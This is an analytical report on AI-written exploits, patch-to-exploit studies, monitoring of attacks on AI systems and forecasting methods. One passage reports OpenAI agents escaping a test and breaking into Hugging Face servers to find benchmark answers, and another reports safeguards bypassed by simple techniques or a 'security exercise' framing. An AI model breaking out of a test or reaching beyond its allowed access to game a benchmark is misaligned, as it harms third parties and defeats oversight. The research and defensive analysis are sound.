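The people who hijacked Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant wrote no code, but exploiting a flaw in ordinary software, including the software around an AI model, usually takes code that few people can write. In 2026 AI models became able to write much of that code within hours, often for a few thousand dollars or less. Yet records through mid-2026 show no matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploit soon after publication.

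### Where the time goes

Someone who wants to profit from a software flaw has to find it, write code that exploits it, choose and reach victims, and turn the access into money. Public disclosure removes the first step, so AI that finds flaws matters most before disclosure. In two weeks working with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

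AI has also made exploit writing much faster, but it helps less with reaching victims. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes criminals who use models to profile targets and translate messages. They still have to locate vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

AI has probably sped up getting paid less than any other part of an attack, because a model can't make a company pay a ransom or stop a bank from reversing a transfer. But Rapid7 says models can find the valuable documents in a large haul of stolen files, and that criminals sell deepfake services for opening accounts under false names. Such accounts could ease the shortage of money mules that Herley described.

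Faster exploit writing shortens only one step of an attack, so the slower steps limit the overall speedup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing an exploit takes 20 days, reaching victims takes 10 and getting paid takes 15. If AI cuts the 20 days to one, the delay before the first attack falls from 30 days to 11 (63%), and the delay before the first profit from 45 days to 26 (42%).

Attackers often put off developing a new exploit because older ones still make money. In the model by Allodi and colleagues, the wait depends on the logarithm of the new exploit's cost. With the values used earlier, a tenfold cut in that cost would shorten the wait by only about a third, from 2.3 years to about 1.5, if the new exploit let the attacker reach few additional machines.

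### From a published fix to a working exploit

Attackers can compare the code before and after a security fix to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models do this. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users haven't patched.

The team gave six models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Each model had three tries per flaw and no internet access. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file on the old version and failed on the fixed one. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, built eight working exploits. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model run without its safeguards, built two.

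Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. For $15,700 in total, Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 Windows fixes into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and no other model completed one.

Neither test covered a whole attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. The times are also the best of three tries.

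Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, came closer to a real attack. They used GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it without the developer's permission. For each of six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, the model received only information public on release day. Each time, it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The limit was 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12.

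| Experiment | Model | Targets | Working exploits | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox engine | Mythos Preview | 18 fixes | 8 | Not given |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Mythos Preview | 21 fixes | 8 | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | GLM-5.3 | 6 releases | 6 | About $1,000 per release, after preparation |
| Ament and colleagues, Chrome | GLM-5.3 | Recent versions | 0 | About $100,000 in total |

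The $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or at least $17,000 for each release it broke. A criminal starting from scratch would have to pay for some of that preparation, but one who obtained a copy of the finished set-up would not. The six successes also overlap, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same extra, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. In the decision rule, the fixed cost F has fallen a lot for Firefox, but an attacker who had chosen Chrome would have lost the money.

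EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also built 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. By comparison, VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws of all kinds in 2025. Once attackers can do the same, a shortage of exploits will no longer explain why they leave most flaws alone.

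### Attack against repair

Defenders can use the same models to fix flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of this work in dollars. It recreates 25 real software systems containing a total of 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Eight AI agents had up to three attempts at each task.

| Task | Best success rate | Rewards for the completed tasks |
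| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a flaw without being told where it is | 12.5% | $3,720 |
| Exploit a flaw from a description | 67.5% | None assigned |
| Repair a flaw from a description | 90% | $14,422 |

The dollar values are what companies pay for reports and fixes, which may be far from what a thief could earn. The best agent at finding flaws earned in total about an eighth of the largest single reward, so it must have missed the most valuable flaw. These agents ran on models from early 2025, and the low score for finding flaws is now badly out of date.

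In BountyBench, a repair passed if the software still worked and one particular exploit failed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker tries a different attack. The October study used five software environments without public solutions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The environments included flaws that the team had reported privately and that nobody had yet fixed.

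On a scale from 0 to 1, repair scored higher than attack in two of the environments, by 0.17 and 0.06, and lower in the other three, by 0.19, 0.33 and 0.52. The team also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws, and the result again depended on the system.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 of 209 | 178 of 209 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 of 209 | 120 of 209 |
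| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 of 209 | 175 of 209 |

The lead for repair in the last row is small enough to be chance.

After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests, or 18%. Some of these tests ran before the repair was finished, so the rate for finished repairs may be lower. In a series of contests where the attacking agent could read each repair, it won 115 of 117 rounds, though a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the repair broke the software. The agents described 12 repairs in the nonpublic environments as complete, but nine were not.

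Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well and scored attack and repair by different criteria, so their averages can't be used to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more. Their results still show that BountyBench's 90% probably overstates the share of repairs that would hold up. Even a perfect repair protects users only after it is installed, and organisations often take weeks to do that.

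### What happened to the flaws that AI found

If AI finds unusually dangerous flaws, attackers should exploit a larger share of them than of other flaws. Garrity combined flaws credited to Anthropic with a list of AI-assisted discoveries from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. By mid-2026, attackers had exploited 14 of these 1,061 published flaws, or 1.3%, close to the general ratio of 1.4%. Garrity separately counted 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Attackers had exploited one of them.

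With 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so AI-found flaws are unlikely to be exploited at several times the 1.4% rate for flaws in general. The Glasswing figure is much weaker evidence. At a 1.4% rate, 126 flaws would yield 1.8 exploited ones on average, with a 47% chance of one or none. Nearly all of the 23,019 findings Anthropic reported also still had no CVE entry, so an exploitation list could not record them.

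The 1.3% and 1.4% figures are close partly by luck, because the general ratio includes many old flaws. Attackers exploited only about 0.6% of new flaws within 31 days. Garrity doesn't give the ages of the 1,061 flaws, so AI-found flaws may be somewhat more attractive to attackers than the comparison implies.

More importantly, these are flaws that somebody reported. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it, and a flaw that a person found goes into the ordinary count even if a criminal uses AI to exploit it. Garrity's 1.3% could be the same even if AI had written the exploits for half of the 495 flaws newly exploited in early 2026.

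### How long before attackers have the same models?

A company can decide who uses its closed model, but it can't recall open weights that people have downloaded. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, using an index of cybersecurity ability from the research group Epoch AI. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

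Other measurements give a shorter lag. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the cybersecurity ability of a closed model from February. GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models on one test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

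These figures are rough estimates of how long a company can keep an ability scarce by restricting its own model. Attackers may get the ability sooner, because they can also use closed models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* shows sellers offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Rapid7 describes a market in stolen AI accounts. Criminals may also ignore a model that would help them, in which case the ability would take longer to appear in attacks.

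The lag also starts when a model is released, not when a flaw is disclosed. GLM-5.3 is already available, so an attacker who reads about a new flaw can start using the model to try to exploit it the same day.

Safeguards will not delay that attacker much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they described their attacks as a security exercise.

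### What criminals do with AI

Criminals notice new models quickly. Nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak.

Most documented use is less dramatic. In June 2026, Rapid7 found that criminals were using AI mainly for routine work such as phishing messages, forged documents and debugging and, contrary to expectations, were not adopting fully autonomous hacking. Many "criminal" chatbots were ordinary models under new names. On the forums that Sophos watched, some users doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, and others worried that AI would take their malware-writing work. More users had been advertising for AI specialists since January.

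Forum posts are a biased sample because sellers exaggerate and attackers with working methods have good reason to keep them secret. Sophos had not verified many of the claims it collected.

In a few incidents, AI did much more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards escaped from a test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a benchmark. According to Heldt and colleagues, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. This was exploitation in the wild, even though no criminal was involved, because Hugging Face had not agreed to a test. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Sophos quotes a forum administrator's account of an attacker who used Claude to help steal data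 from Mexican government networks.

AI can carry out an intrusion, and at least a few attackers seem to be trying it. There are too few cases to tell whether the usual delay between disclosure and attack has changed.

### Has AI collapsed the delay?

Xiao and colleagues think AI has made attackers faster, at least at writing exploits, and suggest that "N-hour" now describes the threat better than "N-day". In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a similar warning. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the agencies that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious users.

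Garrity calls the effect of AI tools so far "real but modest". The number of new flaws that attackers exploit within 31 days has held steady at about 200 per half-year. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in the use of zero-days by September and guessed that attackers still found flaws several years old profitable enough. Continuing to use old flaws would fit Allodi's description of attackers as work-averse.

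Xiao and colleagues measured how fast a model can write an exploit, while Garrity counted how often attackers used one. Both findings can be right if writing exploits was seldom what held attackers back. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack.

Garrity's data ends in June, two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when the risks began to materialise. But disclosures don't measure attacks, and defenders searching their own software with AI would also produce a surge in them. The modest view fits the record up to June, but assuming that it still holds in December would be a mistake.

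Four kinds of data would help to settle the question:

- **Early attacks on new flaws.** If the delay is collapsing, attackers should exploit far more than 200 of the flaws published in a half-year within 31 days, starting with those published after August 2026. A rise to 210 could easily be chance, but a rise to 260 would be hard to explain that way.
- **Attacks on flaws that used to be too much trouble.** Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the Anthropic test, and Mythos Preview managed to trigger 13 of them. If criminals gain the same ability, such flaws should make up a growing share of those they exploit.
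- **Delays counted from the first public fix.** In the Firefox test, a fix was public for a median of 19 days before users received it. An attack during that gap may look like a zero-day in records that start with the CVE entry. If attackers are using AI to read fixes, delays should shrink first for open-source software, where the fixes are easiest to read.
- **Evidence from investigations.** Logs from AI providers and traces on attackers' machines could show whether AI wrote a particular exploit. Without them, a faster attack might only mean a more experienced attacker.

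How much AI tools help attackers against AI systems probably depends on whether writing exploit code was an obstacle. Tools such as Langflow have public source code and ordinary software flaws, so a forecaster should expect attackers to need less time to write an exploit after a fix is released. Help with writing exploits would have made little difference to the thefts through Bankrbot and Meta's assistant, which required no exploit code.

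## What monitoring sees and what it misses

Records through mid-2026 show no surge in early attacks on new flaws, but an attack enters the records only if somebody notices and reports it. Evidence of exploitation comes mainly from six kinds of source, and each misses different attacks.

| Source | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telemetry, the records that security software sends back from customers' machines | Known attack patterns | Attacks with no detection rule, and organisations that don't use the software |
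| Honeypots | Attackers who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine | Attacks on a chosen victim, or ones that need a real user or mailbox |
| Investigations after a breach | How and when an intruder got in | Breaches nobody noticed, and steps that left no logs |
| Victims' reports | Visible losses, such as a missing payment | Quiet theft of data, and losses that victims prefer to hide |
| Public web archives | Text planted on public pages | Emails and private files, and whether any AI system obeyed |
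| Incident databases | Cases that journalists or volunteers submit | Cases too technical or too quiet to make the news |

The last of these biases is easy to see in the AI Incident Database. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) matched 320 of its incidents to AI companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, and misinformation another 15%. Users can see these harms and newspapers like to cover them, but a company may fix a security flaw quietly or never notice the attacker.

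### Who reported VulnCheck's 495 flaws

VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 draws on many observers. Garrity counted 79 sources that were the first to report exploitation of at least one of the 495 flaws. The top six were Patchstack (70 flaws), CrowdSec (64), Shadowserver (57), VulnCheck itself (37), Wordfence (20) and CISA (19). Together they account for 54% of the list, and the other 73 sources averaged about three flaws each.

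Patchstack and Wordfence both concentrate on WordPress, which helps explain why content management systems appear so often on the list. If two companies monitored AI agents as closely, the number of known attacks on agents would probably rise even if attackers did nothing new.

VulnCheck's honeypots, which are real vulnerable machines, recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, or 12%. A forecaster with only that evidence would have estimated the ratio of exploited to published flaws at about 0.17% instead of 1.4%. CISA's list included 12 of the 61, so a forecaster who relied on it would have missed four-fifths of them.

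The honeypots recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 exploited flaws in AI products (36%), compared with 51 of the 467 in other software (11%). AI products therefore make up 16% of the exploited flaws in the honeypot data but only 5.7% of the full list. A forecaster who used honeypots to compare AI products with other software would get a share for AI almost three times as high as on the full list.

Agreement between lists is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the lists share information. 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage* shows that on 30 November 2026, CISA's list included 72 of the 92 flaws that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had marked as exploited. For 56 of those 72 flaws, the two agencies' listing dates were the same.

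A new EU law may soon change the counts of exploited flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws to the EU within 24 hours of learning about them, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The law firm Freshfields describes a test for active exploitation that is close to CISA's. Organisations that support open-source projects don't have to report until 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and many of the exploited AI tools are open source. A jump in recorded exploitation of commercial products this winter may therefore be due to the law.

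### Decoys that imitate AI systems

Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* argues that researchers who attack their own test systems mostly learn about themselves. Several teams have therefore put decoy AI systems on the internet and waited for strangers to attack them.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a decoy that imitates Ollama but has no model behind it. They ran four copies for 84 days, two on a commercial cloud and two on a university network, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. In nearly 80% of the interactions, visitors only asked which software or models the machine was running. A few visitors tried to read private files or install cryptocurrency miners.

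About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four copies, and the busiest copy recorded almost eight times as many interactions as the quietest. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one copy, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but their decoy could hardly have attracted any, because it had no agent reading emails or web pages.

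Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, ran decoys (honeypots) that imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks. Three IP addresses sent 601 requests containing a program that steals cloud credentials. The decoys were also meant to record attackers carrying out a series of agent actions or using planted passwords, but neither happened. The researchers had not leaked the passwords anywhere that thieves would look, and an attacker could unmask the decoys by asking a question that needed reasoning. They call the null result "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world". Decoys may also miss more attackers as AI hacking tools improve. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which one such tool identified 97% of open-source honeypots when told what to look for, and 19% when not told.

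The security company Zenity runs a larger network that includes decoy agents, and its *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Attackers began trying to exploit one flaw in LiteLLM within five days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026. Others used the decoys as free computing power. One directed an autonomous hacking agent at a French online shop, and a group ran five AI agents through a decoy after using up its own paid credits. None of the main findings involves fooling an agent with planted text.

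The best decoy evidence of prompt injection comes from another security company, Wiz. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes how attackers got decoys running LangChain, Flowise and two other tools to execute commands. In successful sessions, the attackers then installed cryptocurrency miners. Wiz attributes the command execution to prompt injection, but it did not capture the prompts and published only a reconstruction of what they probably looked like. An ordinary software flaw might leave similar traces, so the attribution is plausible but unproven.

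### Why attacks on models leave so few records

An ordinary user is unlikely to recover the text of an attack if even a company that owns a decoy can't. Suppose hidden text on a shopping page makes an assistant recommend a worse product. The recommendation looks normal to the user, and the shop's server records a normal visit. Nobody can reconstruct the attack later unless the assistant's operator kept everything the model read.

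Any list that requires a CVE number leaves out techniques such as prompt injection. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, write that a model tailored to one user may have a flaw that affects nobody else, and that people sometimes keep a flaw secret because no patch is possible. Companies can also keep successful attacks secret. The newsletter article *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* mentions attack stories that people share only in private forums.

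Researchers who find a flaw may have nowhere to report it. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI. Fourteen policies mentioned prompt injection, but only ten of the 264 companies explicitly invited reports of it. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them.

Companies that refused reports said, for example, that the model was behaving as expected or that nobody could reproduce the problem consistently. OpenAI wrote that such issues "cannot be fixed directly". Other companies accept reports without advertising it. Cursor's policy, for example, doesn't mention AI, but the company has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code.

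Vendors were also slow to update their policies. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model by querying it, but Piao and colleagues found no company that explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, but some of the study's dates may be wrong, since it lists Asana as accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, two years before Willison named the technique. The data ends in August 2025, so more companies may accept reports now.

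These policies mainly affect reports of flaws, which are not evidence of attacks. But without a report, a flaw may never get a public date or a detection rule, and then defenders don't know what to look for.

### How 91,403 sessions became 91,000 attacks

Monitoring can also make attacks look more common than they are. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on decoys imitating Ollama between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the US has, to find out which models would answer. GreyNoise believes a professional attacker was building a list of targets, because both addresses had long histories of exploiting other flaws. That may be right, but CISA does not count scanning as exploitation.

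A second, smaller campaign did try to exploit flaws. GreyNoise judged that the people behind it were probably security researchers or bug hunters.

Later coverage mostly dropped these distinctions. Hackread titled its report *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers*, and ThaiCERT titled its own *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems*. Pignati (2026), in *GreyNoise Confirmed*, declared that the "era of theoretical AI risk has officially ended". Anyone searching for evidence would find at least four reports, all based on the same sessions.

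It is often impossible to tell from a request what the sender intends. Zenity Labs recorded roughly 60,000 greetings and version checks from 235 addresses between February and June 2026, none of which contained an exploit. Zenity concluded that the activity was probably malicious, partly because other security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. But those services may flag an address simply because it scans a lot, in which case the argument is partly circular. Intent can be unclear even after a successful break-in. The intruder at Cline, for example, may have been a bug hunter.

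Articles about an attack can look like the attack itself. Khodayari and colleagues' search results, for example, included tutorials and news stories that looked like attacks. RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup* reduces this confusion for software flaws by recording mentions, published proofs of concept and observed exploitation separately.

Many companies that run decoys also sell protection. Zenity builds its detection rules from what its decoys record, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise alarming cases. The recorded requests can still be real, and the two university teams also found a few serious attacks among much more probing. A large total may contain very few of the events a forecaster cares about. Reworr and Volkov (2024) built a decoy to detect AI agents carrying out attacks, and found eight possible ones among 8.1 million hacking attempts.

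### Correcting the count

A forecaster can correct for both kinds of error by removing duplicates and false alarms, then dividing by the share of attacks that monitors detect:

estimated attacks = (distinct incidents × share that are real attacks) ÷ detection rate

Suppose 40 articles describe ten distinct incidents, and four of those turn out to be researchers' tests or harmless scans, leaving six real attacks. If monitors detect 20% of attacks, the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30. If they detect 50%, it is 12, and if they detect 5%, it is 120. Careful reading can establish that six attacks were real, but the detection rate is mostly a guess, so the estimate should be a range.

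The formula is no help when there are no reports, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. The better question is how likely monitors are to miss everything. If they have an independent 20% chance of detecting each attack, the chance that five attacks all go unseen is

(1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

| Detection rate | Chance that five attacks all go unseen | Attacks needed before the chance of missing all of them falls below 5% |
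| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |

Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking it equally likely that there have been five attacks or none. With a 20% detection rate, a lack of reports should lower the probability of five attacks from 50% to about 25%:

(0.5 × 0.33) ÷ (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 25%

The calculation assumes that monitors miss each attack independently. In practice they may detect nearly every attack that steals a payment and almost none that only alters an answer. If payment thefts are 20% of all attacks, the average detection rate is still about 20%. But if one group carries out all five attacks by the same method, the chance that nobody sees any of them is about 80%, not 33%.

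Missed attacks also lengthen the measured delay. If each attack has an independent 20% chance of being detected, the first one detected is, on average, the fifth. With one attack a month, the measured delay will be about four months too long on average.

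## Building and testing a forecast

People have published predictions about attacks on AI systems for years, but nobody can say whether most of them came true. A testable forecast specifies an event, a deadline, a probability and the evidence that will show whether the event happened. The forecaster can calculate the probability in a few lines of arithmetic after estimating how many systems an attack could reach, how often attackers will try it and how often they will succeed.

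### How earlier predictions turned out

The research firm Gartner made the most precise-looking prediction. Its *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020) forecast that through 2022, 30% of "AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. Gartner (2019) had announced the same trends the previous October without this figure.

The deadline passed almost four years ago, but nobody can score the forecast, because Gartner didn't define "AI cyberattack". If the term covers only attacks on a model's behaviour, the three techniques accounted for most of the attacks known in 2022. If it also covers every scam written with AI's help, their share was probably close to zero.

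Surveys also don't settle whether Gartner's 30% forecast was correct. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got around their AI systems. About 24 (17.3%) said yes, of whom three described evasion and two described poisoning. Those five are 21% of the 24, but this can't be compared directly with Gartner's 30% because it counts respondents rather than attacks, and one respondent may have seen many attacks. Gartner (2025) later found that 32% of 302 security leaders reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt within 12 months. This doesn't confirm the forecast, because it is a share of organisations and prompt attacks weren't among the forecast's three techniques.

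Bruce Schneier's prediction was less precise but has held up better. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, published on Schneier on Security, he predicted that most attacks on machine-learning systems would exploit insecure software, not the model. An intruder could break into the system and swap the labels for stop signs and speed limits instead of designing stickers that make a stop sign look like a speed limit. Schneier compares this to cryptography, where researchers publish ways to break ciphers but real attackers usually bypass the cipher because the surrounding software is weaker.

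The flaws in 28 AI products on VulnCheck's list fit this view. So does the lack of known attacks using gradients, although the evidence for that is thinner than the number of papers suggests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it takes this from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it isn't a second finding. The Cline and Bankrbot attacks are harder to classify, because the attackers manipulated a model but the damage depended on what the surrounding software let the model do. Schneier set no deadline and no way of counting such cases. A scorable version would be "More than half of the attacks on AI systems with a confirmed victim in 2027 will begin with an ordinary software flaw."

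The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes closer to forecasts that can be scored. It uses fixed phrases such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", each with a published probability range. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covered the two years from January 2024, which have now passed. In it, the NCSC judged that the more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were unlikely before 2025. This was probably right. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first largely autonomous cyberattack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But the NCSC didn't define "more advanced", and the assessment excluded attacks on AI systems.

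NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged that attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems as a way into other systems, and they have. It also judged that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation. Rapid7's median supports this but Garrity's count of early exploitation doesn't, so whether the judgment was right depends on which dataset is used, and the NCSC didn't specify one.

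In a third judgement, the NCSC said that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027". In June 2026 an attacker known as JadePuffer used an AI agent to break into a company's systems, steal credentials and wipe a database. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reported that the security company Sysdig considered this the first ransomware attack that AI had run from start to finish, but CyberScoop reported that the agent hadn't carried out every step. The NCSC was therefore wrong by Sysdig's description, but right if "fully automated" means that AI carries out every step. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "to 2027" could mean the start or end of that year.

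| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner: 30% of AI cyberattacks use three named techniques | End of 2022 | Too vague to score |
| Schneier on Security: most attacks go through ordinary software | None | Supported so far, but not scorable |
| NCSC: more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | End of 2024 | Probably right |
| NCSC: attackers will exploit AI systems | 2027 | Right |
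| NCSC: AI will shorten the time to exploit | 2027 | Depends on the dataset |
| NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | 2027 | Disputed |
| Google: prompt injection will grow in scale and sophistication | "Near future" | Too vague to score |

Google gave good reasons for its forecast in April 2026. AI systems had become more valuable targets, and attackers had begun to automate their work. Google could have made the forecast testable by predicting, for example, that its next scan would find at least twice as many malicious injections per billion pages.

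Some warnings cannot be tested by a set date. KDnuggets' *Machine learning adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb* gives no date for the trouble it predicts. Its author searched more than 145,000 entries in a US database of software flaws and found none about adversarial attacks, which the article treats as a sign of neglect. Someone who believed the warning could also have cited a thousand such entries as proof of the danger. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports the NCSC's view that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection. A perfect defence would count against that view, but the lack of one by any given date would not confirm it.

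The NCSC has since made new predictions. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, sees a "real prospect" of such a rise, although experts had not yet observed one in exploitation. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. To make this view testable, a forecaster who agrees with Horne could estimate the probability of more than 160 such incidents in the following year.

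### From attempts to a probability

The hazard rate of successful attacks is the product of three quantities:

hazard rate = attempts per exposed system per year × number of exposed systems × chance of success on a deployed system

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 companies use a certain email agent, outsiders try a particular attack on one in 500 of them each year, and 1% of attempts succeed:

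0.002 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 0.2 successful attacks a year

The total hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over the forecast period. Here it is 0.3 over 18 months. This is the expected number of successful attacks, not a probability, and it can be greater than one. To get a probability, divide the period into n short intervals. The chance of no success in any one interval is about 1 − H/n, so the chance of none at all is (1 − H/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−H), which gives

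P(at least one success) = 1 − exp(−H) = 1 − exp(−0.3) ≈ 26%

If monitors detect a share d of successful attacks, the chance that anyone observes one is

P(observed) = 1 − exp(−d × H)

With a 20% detection rate, the chance of a reported attack is 1 − exp(−0.06), or about 6%. A forecaster could be right that an attack has a 26% chance of happening and still lose most bets settled by news reports.

The formula also gives the chance of at least one attempt if the forecaster leaves out the chance of success. In this example, outsiders make 20 attempts a year, so at least one attempt is practically certain. Forecasters should estimate the chance of success from tests on products where possible, since road-sign patches were far less effective against commercial cars than against research models.

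The attempt rate is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it can jump when an attack becomes more profitable than the alternatives. Suppose the total hazard for next year is 0.02 while phishing pays better, but would be 2 if the attack paid better. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that it will. The correct method is to calculate a probability for each case and then average them:

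0.8 × (1 − exp(−0.02)) + 0.2 × (1 − exp(−2)) ≈ 19%

Averaging the two hazards before converting to a probability gives 0.416 and a probability of 34%, which is much too high. Most of that average comes from the case in which attackers succeed twice a year, and a second success doesn't raise the probability of at least one.

### What nine quiet years can show

A forecast should give an attack a rate above zero even if the attack has never happened. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which is a set of weights on possible rates, and then adjusts the weights to fit the record. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who knows very little about the rate. It gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ, which favours low rates without ruling out high ones.

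Suppose no events occurred during a past exposure of E. A rate of λ had a chance of exp(−λE) of producing that result, so the forecaster multiplies its weight by this amount. High rates lose most of their weight. The chance of another quiet period with exposure e is then the average of exp(−λe) over the new weights. Adding up the weights over all rates gives √(π/E) before the new period and √(π/(E + e)) after it, and the ratio of the two is √(E/(E + e)). Therefore

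P(first event in the next period) = 1 − √(E/(E + e))

With nine event-free years at constant exposure, E is 9 and e is 1:

1 − √(9/10) ≈ 5%

If exposure doubled every year, starting from one unit, the nine years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 units, and the next year adds 512:

1 − √(511/1,023) ≈ 29%

If exposure doubles every year, the next year brings as much exposure as all the previous years combined, so the quiet record provides about as much evidence as a single quiet year at the new level. More years of doubling would hardly change the forecast, which would still be 29% after 20 years.

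| Growth in exposure per year | Past exposure | Next year's exposure | Chance of a first event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 1 | 5% |
| 20% | 20.8 | 5.2 | 10% |
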